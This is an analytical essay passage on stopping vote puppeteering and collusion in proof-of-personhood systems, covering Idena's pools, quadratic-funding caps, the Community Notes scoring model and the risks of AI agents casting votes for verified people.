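Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that Idena kept out bots but not "humans acting like programmable bots". They argue that stopping such puppets is the same problem as stopping collusion. In the public records, a puppeteer's pool of accounts looks like a group of friends who have chosen to share an operator, because the accounts act together in both cases. The two differ in who has the information and the power.

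If 50 club members vote the same way, the ballots alone can't show whether they belong to a party, trust the same expert, or work for someone who has their keys. Trying to ban all coordination would also punish families and parties, so the three authors reject it.

The claim that the two problems must be solved together goes too far. A party member who dislikes the party's candidate can vote for another one in a private booth without the party knowing, but a puppet whose operator holds the key has no such choice. Secret ballots and private registration protect that choice, so they reduce puppeteering without preventing voluntary coordination, such as voting with one's party. Likewise, a couple who discuss an election and agree have each kept control of their vote, but a wife whose husband fills in her ballot has not, even if she would have voted the same way.

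Delegation passes this test if the person knows about it and can end it. On Idena, members of a pool could leave and regain their vote after three rounds, which was a real choice for someone who held their own key. Account balances gave some indication of which pools were puppeteered. Accounts in family pools held about 1,600 coins on average, compared with about 64 in puppeteered pools, whose operators kept cashing out. But puppeteers could learn to hide this pattern if a system began to punish it.

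Ohlhaver and colleagues also extend the idea of a puppet to people whose beliefs depend too heavily on one source of information. That may be a problem for democracy, but it is a different problem from people selling or handing over their votes. If being persuaded made someone a puppet, an election organiser would have to judge whose opinions were their own, and no verification system could do that fairly.

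### Counting like-minded voters for less

A system can give less weight to people who vote alike without finding out why they do. Ohlhaver and colleagues favour this approach, though they only sketch it. Idena's rule of one vote per pool was a crude version. Under it, solo accounts held 89% of the votes, so they could change the protocol in ways that made puppeteering less profitable. But the rule also gave a family of four who shared a node only one vote between them. It also relied on pools declaring themselves, which they did to save money. An operator who cared more about votes could have run every account separately and hidden among the solo accounts.

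Other versions look for the pattern in people's choices. Gitcoin's cap on matching money for each pair of donors is one example. Buterin proposed a formula for such a cap in 2019, called pairwise-bounded quadratic funding. If a pair's shared donations would normally attract an amount s, the rule counts it as

M × s / (M + s)

where M is a fixed limit. With M at $10, two strangers who overlap slightly, with s at $1, keep 91 cents. Two accounts that always give to the same projects, with s at $90, keep only $9, and can never reach $10.

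Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add corrections to posts, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each person's rating of a note as

baseline + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

and finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings. The system shows a note only if its quality score is high enough. Support that comes from people who share the note's viewpoint goes into the last term, so it doesn't raise the score.

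Suppose 900 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 100 have −1, the baseline is 0.5, and everyone is equally generous. All 900 call note A helpful and none of the 100 do. Its quality is 0 and its viewpoint is 0.5, because 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. If 80% of each group call note B helpful, its quality is 0.3 and its viewpoint is 0. Note B ranks higher, although note A has 90% support. The real system also penalises large values, which changes the numbers slightly. If the 900 were puppets, adding 9,000 more would not raise note A's quality.

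But if the 900 are independent people, the rule has overruled a large majority. That may be acceptable for choosing which notes to show, since a correction that convinces only one side does little good. In an election, it would mean that people's votes no longer count equally. For example, if 300 residents of a flood-prone village voted for a sea wall and 200 unconnected people elsewhere voted against it, a rule that counted a bloc as the square root of its size would give the villagers about 17 votes. They would lose because they all have the same good reason to agree.

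Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that democracy has never consisted only of equal votes. James Madison, a framer of the US constitution, wanted divided powers and representation to keep any one faction from taking over. But these don't give a person's vote less weight because of whom they agree with. Requiring a larger majority or guaranteeing rights can also protect minorities, and both keep every vote equal.

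A patient puppeteer can also avoid detection by having half of the accounts vote with the other side for months, then having them all vote together when it matters. To notice any pattern, the system must link each person's choices over time, which secret ballots and one-time codes are designed to prevent. These methods therefore suit grants and public ratings much better than elections.

### When an AI agent votes for a verified person

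People can also hand their votes to software. In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets an AI agent carry cryptographic proof that a unique, verified human is behind it, according to BlockEden.xyz's *AI Agents Need Proof of Humanity*. Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to verify that a real person approved particular actions by an AI system, Axios reported in *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that by October World was also offering banks a way to check AI agents.

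These products are mainly for purchases and account access, but a poll could use the same kind of proof. It would stop someone from passing off 10,000 agents as 10,000 voters if the poll counted the people behind them. It would not show who decided how the agents voted.

Whether a voting agent is a puppeteer's tool depends on who can change its instructions and whether the voter would find out about a change in time to stop it. Suppose Ann tells her agent to support lower fees, sees each ballot before it goes out, and can change it or dismiss the agent. She is delegating her vote, as she might to a colleague at a meeting. But suppose a million people install a free agent and leave it on its default settings, and the company behind it then changes those settings, altering a million votes. Every vote still comes from a unique person who accepted the terms, but the company has the kind of control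 that Idena's operators had.

Asking for approval of each ballot helps. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that verification must link deliberate approval to specific actions, and a face check alone doesn't do that. Idena's members were present at every ceremony, after all. But someone whose agent presents forty ballots a week will probably stop reading them and approve them out of habit, and a record of forty taps would look the same whether or not they had read the ballots.

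A lasting, detailed record of approval protects the customer in a bank transfer but undoes the secret ballot in voting. If the record shows that Ann approved a particular ballot, she can give it to a buyer as proof of how she voted. A voting agent would have to prove that it acts for one eligible person without leaving Ann, or the company that runs the agent, any way to prove how she voted.
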